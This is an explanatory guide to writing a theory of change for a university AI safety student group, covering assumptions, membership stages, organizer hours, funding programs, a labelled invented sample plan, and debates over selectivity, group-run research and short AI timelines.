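# Writing a theory of change for a university AI safety group

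## What is a theory of change, and why are student AI safety groups asked to write one?

A theory of change is a written account of how a group expects its activities to lead to its goals, including the assumptions behind each step. Charities, foundations, government agencies and student AI safety groups write them. AI safety is the field that tries to reduce risks from advanced AI, including the risk that people lose control of it.

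In a small theory of change, a group offers free dinner once a week, which attracts students who would never have come to a lecture. A few of them join the group's reading group on AI risk, and after a term they know enough to apply for a research placement. One of them gets a placement, and it leads to a job at a safety organization.

The same group's mission statement might be "helping advanced AI go well", which states a goal but not how the group will reach it. A list of its activities would include the dinner and the reading group, but wouldn't explain why either should lead anyone to become a researcher. Its budget would show only what it spent. Organizers could have all three documents in good order while the group achieved nothing, and the documents would do little to help them work out why.

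A theory of change consists of claims that can turn out false. People who come for pizza may not come back for a reading. A term of reading may be poor preparation for a placement whose supervisors want good programmers. There may be forty applicants for each place. The student who got the job might also have found the placement without the group, in which case the group's counterfactual effect (the difference it made to what its members did) was close to zero.

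The term "theory of change" comes from program evaluation, the field that studies whether social programs work. It spread in the 1990s, when Carol Weiss and other American evaluators were trying to judge neighborhood programs that ran many activities at once and promised results years away. Weiss advised evaluators to have the staff spell out the steps they expected to lead to those results, then check each one. Student groups face a similar problem because members' careers unfold long after the organizers have graduated.

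### What the groups do

A university AI safety group teaches students about risks from advanced AI, recruits people to work on them, or does some of that work itself. *AI safety university groups*, a post encouraging students to start a group, gives two main goals: getting people interested in working on AI safety, and helping them gain the skills to do it.

The usual first step is an intro fellowship, which despite its name is a course for newcomers. It has about six to eight weekly discussion sessions, usually in groups of six to eight. The Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) runs a selective one. Students meet for two hours, usually around dinner, and do the reading during the session, in cohorts led by people with experience in safety research. The curriculum is adapted from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course from the training organization BlueDot Impact. *I made an AI safety fellowship. What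 I wish I knew* describes a more modest fellowship in Christchurch, New Zealand, which used BlueDot's materials for eight weeks with around nine people each week, most of them studying computer science. It took about 150 hours of work.

Organizers use the term "pipeline" for the sequence of programs that takes someone from first contact with AI safety to work in the field. Kairos, a nonprofit that supports these groups, describes it as a rough funnel in which someone engages with AI safety content, takes a course, builds career capital (skills and credentials that help them get later opportunities), does something like an internship, and finds a full-time role. Student groups mostly handle the early steps, then pass people on to other organizations' programs.

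Adam Kaufman's path is an example of this working. As a student at Harvard, he joined HAIST's reading group and made most of his close friends there. At a HAIST retreat he met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety research organization. He then applied to MATS, a research mentorship program, completed the program at Redwood, and has worked there since. Kaufman thinks the group was "probably fairly counterfactual", meaning that his path would probably have been different without it. Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) includes his story among examples that Bergal admits are cherry-picked to some extent. Bergal makes grants at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

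Some groups' theories of change are little more than a pipeline for members and a reason it should work. *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group* gives a one-line example in which talks and socials attract people, the interested ones choose to join reading groups and labs, and the group then speeds up their careers by improving their awareness of AI safety or their research skills.

Many of these groups began inside effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the best ways to help others and put them into practice. EA groups discuss global poverty and animal welfare as well as AI, and many AI safety groups have become steadily more independent of them. Funders encouraged this. In a 2022 question-and-answer post, Bergal and Zabel, both then at Open Philanthropy, argued that plenty of people would want to prevent human extinction with "no fancy philosophy needed", and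 that an AI safety group might reach students whom an EA group would not. They also thought groups were strongest when the organizers knew and cared about the group's subject, whatever it was.

The number of university AI safety groups worldwide grew from almost none to about 70 in the few years up to late 2024. In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, Chin and Rodskog (2026) counted groups at 37 of the top 100 US universities in July 2026. The two figures cover different sets of universities, so they don't show a trend. Chin and Rodskog explain the gaps by saying that a group starts only when a university has an unusual student who has heard of AI safety without a group's help, knows that support exists, and will put in the hours. With funding from Kairos, they have started actively looking for such students.

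### The argument about talent

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA groups and for a time also supported AI safety groups, has published a theory of change for university groups in general. It defines the term as "a sketch of how actions taken will lead to causing desired outcomes" (CEA, 2023). This definition is looser than the one above because it leaves out the assumptions. CEA says the page is meant to help organizers know what they are trying to do and why anyone is funding them.

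CEA thinks that too few talented people are taking significant action on the world's biggest problems, and that this shortage is one of the main things slowing progress. It thinks money and the spread of ideas matter as well, but may be less neglected. If that is right, a university group is valuable mainly because some of its members will change their career plans, found an organization, or help people who are already doing useful work. CEA concludes that organizers should spend their time deeply engaging the most committed members rather than slightly shifting the choices of many.

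CEA calls career change "one useful frame" for understanding a group's impact. But it does not want groups to aim only at career changes, and it does not advocate pushing people into specific careers.

Funders call this argument the multiplier effect, and Bergal gives the simplest version of it for AI safety. Spending a little time persuading an equally talented friend to do safety work for the rest of their life seems better than spending that time on safety work directly. Bergal points out that this depends on how good the first person's own work would have been and on how easy it is to persuade talented friends. A student group's theory of change depends heavily on the second condition. People often choose careers for accidental reasons, and a weekly discussion group might make no difference.

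The main evidence that it makes a difference comes from a survey Open Philanthropy ran in 2023, following a similar one in 2020. Chin and Rodskog cite the 2023 survey as showing that university groups were the most common career influence among people working on catastrophic risks. Bergal describes the results somewhat more modestly. The respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed relatively likely to. They included employees of AI labs, staff at technical, policy and talent-building organizations, and promising people early in their careers. One section asked them to list, without prompts, the four influences "most important to their current career trajectory".

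| Influence | Respondents who listed it (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours (career advice) | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |

A quarter of the sample named a university group. Respondents also gave answers such as "my partner" and "inherent curiosity", which the published table omits, so the table supports "single most common" only among programs, organizations and authors.

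Bergal notes several weaknesses, starting with the ad hoc way the team found respondents, partly through organizations that do this kind of talent-building. Respondents may also have had the funder's grantees in mind because the funder was asking the questions. The answers mainly capture influences from 2020 to 2022. Bergal notes that before 2023 more people came to AI safety through effective altruism (EA), so much of the track record that AI safety groups now cite is probably that of EA groups.

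An older measure gives a smaller number. Bergal and Zabel reported in 2022 that respondents to their earlier research gave EA groups 6–7% of all the credit they assigned to EA and related sources for putting them on their current path. Two thirds to three quarters of that went to student groups, which is roughly 4–5% of the total. This is compatible with a quarter of people in the field naming a university group, because someone can name a group among four big influences and still credit most of their path to books, friends and later programs. However, the quarter figure sounds much better in a funding application.

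The survey covered people who had ended up in or near the field and asked them to look back. It did not count students who took part in a group, finished the course and went into unrelated work such as banking. The figures therefore support the claim that groups have mattered to some careers, but an organizer can't use either one to estimate how many careers to expect from next year's intro fellowship.

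### What funders want to know

Open Philanthropy found the case strong enough to pay students for organizing. Its University Organizer Fellowship typically offered part-time undergraduates in the United States $21–27 an hour, and full-time organizers there a baseline of $5,500–7,000 a month. Groups could also get money for expenses, commonly $2,000–40,000 a year.

In the 2022 post, Zabel justified spending so much on student groups by arguing that they vary enormously, even among top universities, and that moderate differences between organizers seemed to explain much of the variation. A median group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one. Zabel was fairly confident that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth the money if it made a very strong group five percentage points more likely, leaving aside the other risks of funding students.

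Bergal looked mostly for personal qualities in organizers. They should be truth-seeking and open-minded, understand their subject or know the limits of their understanding, and not put people off. Bergal listed "good strategic judgment in what activities their group should be doing" among the nice-to-haves. Bergal was wary of ambitious organizers with a weak grasp of the material, because they could misrepresent important ideas to many people, and preferred groups with a small core membership and plenty of serious discussion. By August 2022, the program had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly.

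Zabel also conceded that the outputs of group organizing are hard to measure and that the foundation had limited capacity for vetting. A written theory of change would give a grantmaker something to check, but Open Philanthropy's program page asked applicants for less. Stipend applicants gave their hours, their group, a brief description of their role and any relevant experience, and applicants for group expenses gave information about the group and "its plans for the upcoming term". Open Philanthropy seems to have given much more weight to the organizers than to their documents.

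In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed the program and handed the funding of most university AI safety groups to Kairos. It said its view of the groups' value had not changed. It thought that organizers had benefited from more active support and that Kairos was better placed to provide it.

That support had grown out of CEA. In *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, Covarrubias (2023) planned a project that would start at CEA and then leave it, arguing that AI safety groups needed technical training, different ways of communicating, and their own public identity. One result was the Fieldbuilder Support Program, which Kairos later ran. The program paired experienced organizers with newer ones to work on what Kairos called a "semester planning document", and it reached organizers at more than 35 universities.

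Kairos then combined this mentorship with the money from Open Philanthropy. In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (2025), Kairos promised each group $500 initially, and longer-term funding based on a budget the organizers would draft with their mentors' help. It offered stipends to some graduate students, while the older program had also paid undergraduates.

Kairos' application, *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*, has introduction questions, free-response questions, and two short questions that applicants answer on video. Kairos expects it to take about an hour, and each organizer who wants to take part has to complete it individually.

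Experienced organizers who want money without mentorship use a different form, Kairos' *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*. For the spring 2026 round, Kairos asked them to describe their "main goals" for the semester in specific terms, tick the types of activity that would benefit from funding (from reading groups to compute for technical projects), and upload a budget. The form has no question about a theory of change, so applicants aren't asked to explain how their activities and spending are supposed to achieve their goals.

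Kairos asks prospective mentors a question closer to that reasoning. *Apply to be a mentor for Pathfinder*, from late 2025, gives applicants up to three minutes on video, without a polished script, to say what the main priorities of an AI safety or AI policy group should be, and why.

The clearest request for a theory of change has come from other organizers. In 2024, a few of them wanted to pool what AI safety groups had learned, so they invited groups at 11 universities to write roughly two pages each on how they worked, and seven did. The group's theory of change was first on the list of suggested topics. The organizers explained this as the group's target audiences and how it helps them further the goals of AI safety.

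## What does the document contain, and how is it written?

A full theory of change for a student group covers the group's final goal, assumptions, audience, stages of membership, organizer capacity, measures of success and risks. Gabriel Mukobi's 2022 plan for Stanford AI Alignment, which the organizers of Stanford's EA group had just spun off, covers all of these. Mukobi borrowed heavily from organizers at Georgia Tech and Harvard and described most of the untested parts as educated guesses.

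In June 2023, after the group's first academic year, Mukobi added a note to the plan calling the year quite successful but saying that the group had "diverged significantly from some of the plans". The note doesn't list the changes, so readers can't treat the plan as a record of what worked. It is still a good example because Mukobi gave reasons for each step, and readers can check which of those reasons have held up.

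### The goal

Charities usually start one step earlier, with the problem. *Theory of change in ten steps*, which Noble (2019) wrote for the British charity consultancy NPC, advises them to agree on a problem statement of one or two sentences before they discuss their own services.

Stanford's EA organizers had noticed two problems. Their usual outreach seemed to be missing people, since emails advertising an AI speaker had brought strangers to their Monday dinners. Members who had become convinced that AI was the most pressing problem also often lacked the skills and opportunities to do anything about it.

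Mukobi's goal had three levels: a community at Stanford, students in useful careers, and advanced AI going as well as possible for the world. The last is the ultimate purpose, but it is too remote to plan from because no organizer will ever see a reading group's effect on it. The plan should therefore work from the careers, which Noble would call impact, meaning a lasting change that people achieve in their own lives over years. Outcomes are the smaller changes that should appear within weeks or months, such as knowing more or applying for something.

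The goal also has to name the risks the group cares about. Lucy and Josh, who founded the group at the University of British Columbia (UBC), write in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that they welcomed people worried about anything from extinction to deepfakes, although their own emphasis was on catastrophes. People focused on extinction were consistently outnumbered, and most members wanted to talk more about present-day harms. Lucy and Josh now suggest that a group focused on catastrophic risks should start small, establish that focus, and expand later.

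### The assumptions

Mukobi listed seven, and said that different views on them could lead to different plans:

1. AI safety is short of talent, and more talented people working on it would improve the world.
2. Universities have many students who would be good at the work, including governance, security and operations as well as research.
3. Many of those students aren't doing it simply because they have never come across it.
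4. EA groups are not the best way to reach them, partly because some good candidates dislike EA.
5. Many students who do care lack skills, confidence or a mentor, and career guides, regular support and simple accountability would help them a lot.
6. One-on-one meetings with someone already involved are a good way to advance a student's career.
7. People get more done when they work on similar things together and commit publicly to specific goals.

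The first four explain why the group should exist, and the last three explain why its activities should work. Noble calls the second kind "mechanisms" and considers them the most useful part of the exercise, though also one of the hardest. A mechanism is what participants should think, feel or do during an activity for it to have its effect. For example, a mechanism for coworking sessions could be that members finish more because they have told each other what they will finish. An organizer can find out whether this is happening by sitting in on the sessions for three weeks.

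The first assumption needs the most rewriting today. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring material collected that April, describes a field with plenty of junior technical researchers. Research fellowships are expected to produce 2,000–2,500 graduates in 2026, and many of them accept fewer than 3% of applicants. What organizations struggle to find is senior researchers who can mentor the juniors, and generalists who can run operations and training programs. So an organizer who writes "AI safety needs talent" should now say which talent, and how an undergraduate could become it. (University organizers are themselves natural candidates for some of the generalist jobs, but the review found that most of them still want to be researchers.)

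Mukobi's list also has no assumption about timelines, the forecasts of when AI will reach a given level. The plan needed one, because a first-year student in a reading group is years away from a job. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, written in early 2025, starts from such a forecast. It argues that if AI can soon do nearly all remote work, human safety researchers will be largely obsolete, so groups should favor graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years. One reader accepted the deadline but argued that undergraduates would often be the better choice over so short a period, because people with little experience had historically produced some of the best safety work.

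### The audience and the stages

Mukobi wanted to reach almost everyone at Stanford who might be suitable, but other groups choose more narrowly. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv explain why Georgia Tech's group targets first-year undergraduates and graduate students. First-years often haven't decided what to do with their lives, and those who stay can help organize for several years. Graduate students are more qualified, less flaky and more likely to matter if timelines are short. Noble's rule for this part is to name only the people the group works with directly, as precisely as possible, so "talented students" would be too vague.

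Mukobi drew the stages as a tree:

- **Soil (wide outreach).** Organizers email student groups and mailing lists and speak at the start of lectures, all to fill a one-hour introductory session early in the term. The session has free food and books, a talk of about 20 minutes, some discussion and a sign-up form.
- **Roots (a reading group).** Students work through an existing curriculum, which lets them and the organizers find out whether they are suited to the work.
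- **Trunk (training for core members).** Students who are still interested, and who seem promising to the organizers, get regular one-on-one meetings, weekly coworking sessions, retreats, and encouragement to do useful work while they are still studying.
- **Branches (a professional network).** Former members and other professionals come back as mentors and guests, and pass on job openings.

Whether a dropout rate is good or bad depends on the purpose of the stage. Mukobi expected and accepted that a significant number of students would leave during the reading group, mostly because they would realize that they didn't want to work in AI safety. The organizers would try to prevent departures for worse reasons, like boredom or forgotten readings, by sending reminders a day or two before each meeting and having everyone write a question in a shared spreadsheet. In the training stage they no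 longer wanted to filter anyone, and losing a core member would count as a failure.

*The Three Pillars* (gergo, January 2026) sets out a more recent theory of change for local and national EA and AI safety groups, organized into three parts rather than a tree. The first pillar is spreading ideas, mainly through courses. The second is supporting individuals. Organizers ask course facilitators which participants stood out, meet those participants one-on-one, and check on older members every four to six months, including those who already have jobs. The third is connecting people through paper discussions, socials, conferences and newsletters.

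Most of this would fit somewhere on Mukobi's tree, but the two plans differ on how to bring people in. Mukobi's first stage depends on an introductory session. gergo thinks introductory talks are usually a poor use of time, because people feel inspired and then go on living as before. gergo thinks even a talk designed to advertise a course gets too few sign-ups to justify the effort. gergo also lists retreats, which Mukobi planned for core members, among the things most local groups shouldn't prioritize.

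The Three Pillars plan is also much more cautious about ambitious projects. Conferences, research fellowships and visitor programs can be great, but running them well takes experience and getting them funded takes a track record. gergo therefore recommends that new organizers spend at least half a year on activities that other groups have already tried, and expects that by then they will have different ideas about which ambitious project to run.

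Writing the stages down in order tends to expose a missing one. In Noble's guide, a fictional charity mentors teenagers at risk of dropping out of education and work. When it draws its diagram, it finds that it has planned carefully for winning their trust but hardly at all for what happens later, so it adds follow-up support. Student groups can easily make the same mistake by running a good intro fellowship with nothing after it. Georgia Tech's organizers advise having something for people to do right after the fellowship ends.

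### The capacity

Many plans skip this part, and it is the easiest one to check with arithmetic. Mukobi estimated what one organizer could do in a week:

| Activity | Hours |
|---|---|
| Two reading groups of 8 students | 4 |
| Five one-on-one meetings of 30 minutes | 2.5 |
| One event | 3.5 |
| Total | 10 |

One organizer could therefore support 16 reading group fellows and 5 core members, and four could support 64 fellows and 20 core members. Mukobi called the calculation very rough, and probably wouldn't have recommended the plan to a newer community unless it had an established EA group or at least four part-time organizers.

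The estimate looks too low for reading groups. It allows two hours for each, but sessions at Harvard and UBC last that long, which leaves no time for preparing, sending reminders or collecting dinner. UBC's facilitators spent another two to four hours a week choosing readings and planning sessions for their policy reading group, although a group using a ready-made curriculum should need less. The estimate looks too high for events, because multiplying everything by four gives four events a week, when one would be enough.

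Suppose each reading group really takes four hours, and the organizers share a single weekly event. The event takes 3.5 of their 40 hours, and the 20 one-on-one meetings take 10. The remaining 26.5 hours are enough for six reading groups, or 48 fellows, a quarter fewer than in Mukobi's version. That leaves only two and a half hours for booking rooms, handling money and everything else.

The numbers at different stages should also be consistent. Yixiong and Parv estimate that fewer than 20% of Georgia Tech's fellows become engaged members. At that rate, 64 fellows would produce at most 12 new core members, so filling Stanford's 20 places would take about two terms. An organizer who works this out before the term starts might decide to run fewer reading groups and spend more time with the people who stay.

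### The measures of success and the risks

Mukobi's main measure was the number of students who entered useful AI safety careers and would not have done so without the group. Since this number alone would reward quantity over quality, Mukobi added judgments of how skilled and effective those students were after graduating, how strong the community felt, and what the rest of the university thought of the group.

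This is the right thing to find out, but the answer comes too late to help plan next term, so a group also needs shorter-term measures. UBC's founders wrote some down before their first year, including getting one to three students "really excited about AI safety", and later admitted that they hadn't defined "really excited". They now advise organizers to make goals measurable and plan how to track them.

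Noble warns against doing this too early. People in planning workshops who keep asking whether something is measurable may drop an important step because they can't count it. The organizers can follow both pieces of advice by writing the chain of steps first and choosing the numbers last.

The best-known risk for a group like this is that it trains people who become capabilities researchers and make AI more powerful instead of safer. Mukobi had two answers to this worry. The optimistic one was that organizers would know their members well enough to steer them. They would select for concern about safety before offering training and discuss the risks of particular jobs in one-on-one meetings.

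For the other answer, Mukobi assumed that steering would fail and that the group would produce as many capabilities researchers as safety researchers. Even then, Mukobi thought the extra safety researcher would do significantly more good than the extra capabilities researcher would do harm. Far more people already worked on capabilities, and only a small fraction of their research was likely to speed up the arrival of advanced AI.

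This argument depends on how much good one safety researcher does relative to the harm one capabilities researcher does, a ratio Mukobi didn't estimate. If the good is five times the harm, the group comes out ahead until it produces five capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. If the two are about equal, the group only breaks even in the pessimistic case. A group that relies on this argument should at least track where its members go. It shouldn't count anyone who was heading for a capabilities job anyway, just as it can't take credit for a safety researcher who would have got there without it.

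The risks listed in a theory of change should concern the steps that matter most. Tufts AI Safety published a short theory of change for a weekend AI policy hackathon with a $3,000 prize pool. It covers the problem, the intervention, the anticipated impact and four risks. The organizers said that changing students' career paths was more important than the policy briefs the teams would write, yet at least three of the four risks are about weak briefs: proposals that are technically impossible, proposals that are too broad, and proposals with no means of enforcement. Noble recommends playing a harsh critic at the end of the process, and such a critic would have asked why a weekend should change anyone's career.

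### Planning backward and planning forward

The usual advice to organizers is to start from the result they want and work out what has to happen before it. The Centre for Effective Altruism describes the process this way, and *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* (2022) also says it is important to start from the objective and work backward. The group's founders wanted more and better technical people to pursue careers in AI safety research, and their activities were speaker events, socials, a reading course and supervised research projects.

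A later organizer, who ran the Oxford group for a year, came to regret planning like this. The organizer had reasoned a lot backward from a great outcome and very little forward from what the team was like and what it could do well. Combined with wildly optimistic time estimates, this left the group doing many things to an okay standard and the organizer feeling overstretched and incompetent. The plan also took no account of which work was stressful (logistics, talks and general socials) and which was fun (reading groups, coworking and research sprints). The organizer advises treating energy and enthusiasm as constraints, like time and money.

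The organizer's second regret was keeping the previous year's plan without examining it much, partly from assuming that smarter people had already worked it out. But few approaches had been tried anywhere, so there was little experience to defer to. The activities closely resembled the founders' original ones, and the founders have since noted on their post that they no longer endorse everything in it. The organizer also thought that running someone else's system, even a good one, is less motivating than building one's own.

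This is one person's account, and the organizer warns that colleagues might disagree with all of it. It is also in tension with gergo's advice to begin with what others have tried. A new group can follow both by copying an activity but working out its own reasons for it. For example, it can run the standard reading course in its first term, as long as someone writes down why the course should work for students at this university and when the group will decide whether to keep it.

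Lucy and Josh offer a method for the backward half. Organizers decide on the group's goal, then each program's goal, and only then the program's design. UBC's overall goal was to educate and empower people to work on reducing risks from advanced AI. A program under it might aim to introduce key concepts, explore ways to contribute, deepen knowledge, build career capital or produce something useful. Organizers would therefore ask whether the group wants to introduce more people to AI safety or produce research before asking whether to run a hackathon or a talk. Lucy and Josh recommend this method in hindsight. They based their own choices on mentors, other groups and facilitators' preferences, and they think they could have chosen more carefully.

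They also tell organizers to plan forward by asking what the group is ready to do. Noble puts this near the beginning. A charity first assesses its expertise, connections and funding, and says which approaches it is ruling out and why. It only then chooses the people it will serve, defines the impact it wants for them, and works backward to activities.

Planning forward can add things to a plan as well as cut them. Yixiong and Parv realized that they had been considering only the usual activities of a college club, so they asked what "a group of X students, at X university, with X resources" should do. Georgia Tech has a large research budget and many graduate students, so part of their answer was to run workshops for university decision-makers and tell senior researchers about relevant grants, ideas they would not have found in another group's plan.

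Organizers can make two lists, one of every activity that could plausibly lead to the goal and one of what each organizer does well, enjoys and has time for. Activities on both lists go into the plan, and the document names the rejected ones so that next year's team knows they were considered. If a necessary step appears only on the first list, the group must recruit someone who can do it, send members to another organization for that step, or choose a smaller goal.

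### A sample document

The group below, its university and its organizers are invented. Its three organizers each give 10 hours a week, so the group is smaller than Mukobi's plan called for. Each reading group gets four hours a week instead of Mukobi's two. The number of new core members is based on Georgia Tech's experience, and the number of eventual careers is based on gergo's rough estimate of one to five for every 100 people who take an introductory course.

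> **INVENTED EXAMPLE. Harrow Lake AI Safety: theory of change for the autumn term**
>
> *Goal.* Within two years of joining, some members work on preventing catastrophes from advanced AI. Bias and deepfakes matter too, but another campus group covers them.
>
> *Starting point.* The university has a strong engineering school and no professor working on AI safety. The organizers are Ruth, who likes teaching, Ikenna, who likes one-on-one conversations, and Jonas, who has finished a machine learning engineering course. All three hate running big events.
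>
> *Assumptions.*
> 1. Some engineering students would consider this work but have never met anyone who does it. (Fairly sure.)
> 2. Eight weeks of discussion are enough for them to decide whether to go further. (Fairly sure.)
> 3. Employers want people with security and engineering skills, and a good student can get a first placement within two years. (Unsure. Jonas will ask four people who hire.)
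> 4. AI will not have replaced junior staff by then. (Very unsure, which is why the group favors older students.)
>
> *Audience.* The group is for master's students and final-year undergraduates in engineering and computer science.
>
> *Stages.* Students see a notice in the department newsletter and apply. Twenty-four join a reading group as fellows. Up to four of them become core members, joining the two from last year. Each core member chooses a placement or program to apply for, and they work on this together every week.
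>
> *Weekly hours.* The organizers have 30 hours a week. They spend 12 on three reading groups, 3 on half-hour meetings with six core members, 3 on a coworking evening, 4 on rooms, food, email and money, and 3 on their own meeting. They keep 5 free for whatever goes wrong.
>
> *Not this year.* The group won't run speaker events, hackathons or retreats, which need skills the organizers don't have or hours they can't spare.
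>
> *Measures.* By the last week of term, at least 14 fellows still attend and every core member has applied for something. If fewer than 10 fellows still attend, the group will run one reading group next term and spend the time on core members. Of the 48 fellows in a full year, the group expects between none and two to end up working in the field.
>
> *Risks.* Members may take jobs making AI more powerful, so Ikenna will discuss this with each core member before they apply anywhere. Older students leave soon, so the organizers will look for a successor by week six. The reading groups may attract only people who were already convinced, so the application form asks what applicants plan to do without them.
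>
> *Review.* In the last week of term, all three organizers and one outsider will reread this page. Next year's team must rewrite the assumptions in their own words before using it.

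## Should a group put education, talent search or research output first?

Suppose an intro fellowship has one place left and three applicants. A first-year philosophy student has only just heard of AI risk. A mathematics student has won international medals but doubts that the risk is real. A PhD student in machine learning is already worried and wants something to work on. A group that puts education first should probably take the philosophy student, who would learn the most. A group that puts talent search first (finding the few students most likely to do valuable work and giving them most of its attention) would want the medalist. A group that mainly wants research output would offer the PhD student a project instead of the course.

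The choice also determines how organizers spend their week, because three people with ten hours each can't do education, talent search and research all well. Education means running as many discussion groups as they can find facilitators for. Talent search means having long one-on-one conversations with a handful of people, and research means finding mentors and keeping projects going through exam season.

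Mission statements tend not to rank education, talent search and research output. The AI Safety Student Team at Harvard (formerly HAIST) aims to reduce catastrophic risks "through research, education, and capacity building". It describes its members as technical and policy researchers, and also runs reading groups, workshops and speaker events.

HAIST did outreach first, then selection, then research. It began in 2022, after a semester in which students had handed out books on existential risk and run reading groups and weekly dinners. The founders then individually invited people considering a career in alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend). They presented the club as a research group, partly because this attracted members, but members' own research projects were only a plan for the following semester. A new group that copies only HAIST's current mission statement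 would miss this order.

### What organizers voted for

The 2024 exercise in which seven groups wrote about how they worked ended with a workshop, where about 15 organizers voted on 21 claims. (Organizers from 13 groups took part in the exercise as a whole.) Five of the claims bear on what a group should put first:

| Claim | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Accept fewer than half of applicants to the intro fellowship | 9 | 2 |
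| Select for talent over motivation | 3 | 9 |
| Research projects are generally a good activity after the intro fellowship | 7 | 5 |
| Even intro fellowships should have hands-on content, such as coding | 2.5 | 7 |
| Most groups do too little outreach to faculty | 8 | 3 |

These are opinions, since nobody had compared what later happened to students from selective and open fellowships. The organizers also recommended selectivity only for groups with enough applicants, so the advice doesn't apply to a group with room for everyone who applies.

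The votes favor talent search, but specifically a search for motivated people. The wording may have exaggerated this preference, because the claim about talent used the example of turning away someone who is highly motivated to join a technical fellowship but has no experience in computer science or machine learning. An organizer could find that too harsh and still care a lot about talent. Everyone wanted to discuss this claim further.

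*AI safety groups should imitate career development clubs* makes the case for going after talent more directly. Its author had marketed Columbia's EA group with posters that invited students to talk about AI, which drew applicants but not the talented machine learning students. By contrast, ML @ Berkeley admits around 7% of applicants, and its 50 members each put in 15 unpaid hours a week on projects and courses. The post suggests first offering what ambitious students want, which is skills, publications and other ambitious students. Organizers at the University of Southern California tried a curriculum full of technical projects and attracted 30 students with strong machine learning backgrounds in their first semester.

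An Oxford organizer replied that machine learning students want research projects so badly that they will join a safety group to get one. If the projects come before an introductory course, the group can't easily tell who cares about safety, and it may train people to make AI more powerful. The author suggested running a technical training program before the projects, so that organizers could see who cared about the risks during the program.

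That might work, but it gives up some of the original appeal, since students would again have to take a course before they got a project. ML @ Berkeley can select on ability alone, whereas a safety group also has to find out what applicants want to do with it. Georgia Tech's experience supports the Oxford organizer. According to Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025 2026*, almost every member who completed a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to stay in the field, had shown an interest in AI safety early on. (Organizers may also have given the interested members more of their time, which would produce the same pattern.)

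### Should the group run research itself?

The 7–5 vote on research projects reflects a real dispute. At the 2024 workshop, organizers said groups that had tried their own research had seen mixed success at most. Some argued that a student group has no advantage in teaching basic research skills unless it has very good graduate students, because professors can usually offer an undergraduate a better first project. Organizers widely agreed that groups should generally send members to outside mentorship programs, which leaves organizers free for work that only a local group can do.

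One such program is SPAR, which pairs students and professionals with mentors for three-month remote projects and doesn't require research experience. It has become much harder to get into since that discussion. Kairos, which runs it, received 6,000 applications for the round it described in September 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Many of the extra applications were weak, so a good student's chances are higher than the overall acceptance rate. Still, a theory of change that has members going on to SPAR needs to cover what happens to those who are rejected.

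In a 2025 comment on the plans that Yixiong and Parv published for Georgia Tech, a University of Chicago organizer wrote that an impressive first-year with no research experience probably wouldn't get into SPAR, so university groups should provide that experience. Chicago's group used experienced organizers as research managers and needed only a little time from outside mentors. The organizer estimated that a first research experience brings a student about a year closer to being qualified for a safety organization, although becoming qualified would still take three years or more in total.

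Two people from Georgia Tech replied. One agreed that a first research experience is valuable but wanted to reserve it for the best people, who would learn most on a highly competent team. The other, an organizer, doubted that many students needed one. More than 95% of the new undergraduates who asked to do research with the group already had some exposure to technical research. This organizer thought a first published paper on AI safety was a more useful milestone.

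The two groups may attract different students. A beginner's project adds little if most applicants have already worked in a lab, but if most haven't, it could save them the year that the Chicago organizer described. An organizer could find out by asking about lab experience on the application form.

Georgia Tech's group later tried running research projects. Organizers suggested ideas, sorted people into teams and mentored them. They expect only two of the six projects to produce something publishable, and both took far longer than planned. Participants and managers mostly blamed a lack of time. The organizers also think they picked the wrong people, because it's easy to agree to a project and then slack off. They then asked fellowship graduates to read SPAR's project list, propose follow-up ideas and do a sprint of one or two weeks. They offered to help find a mentor, but nobody continued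 independently afterwards.

Members of the same group have still done plenty of research. Georgia Tech counts 13 papers by members at top conferences over two years, though it doesn't separate projects the group set up from members' work in ordinary labs. Glenn Matlin, a PhD student and member, has recruited many undergraduates from the group for his own projects and calls the group "like a third lab". This arrangement avoids the main weakness of the six projects, because a PhD student has a strong reason to finish the paper. Most groups would probably do better to introduce members to people who already do research than to manage the research themselves.

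### Do short timelines favor graduate students?

*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, from early 2025, argues that AI, if humans still control it, will soon take over safety research, so groups should prioritize people who can contribute before then. This argument depends on the forecast being right and on graduate students and skilled researchers being more likely than undergraduates to contribute in time.

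The post recommends that groups seek out professors as well as graduate students, run selective training for people who are already skilled, and prefer small gatherings to large events. This is nearly the opposite of wide outreach like the introductory session in Stanford's plan. Students with technical skills who can't contribute to technical research in time should consider governance, where, according to the post, there is less to learn before reaching the frontier.

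The forecasts behind the deadline have changed several times since. In early 2025 the post relied partly on Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose median was 2027. By the start of 2026, his median for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers was late 2029, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved a more demanding milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, into 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. This means AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AIs, even if it could hire the best humans in the world. They all now think it will probably arrive that year unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI progress. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

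Their biggest reason was an estimate by the evaluator METR that AI progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. Even in the most aggressive of their August forecasts, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4%. They published quickly and warn that the modeling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

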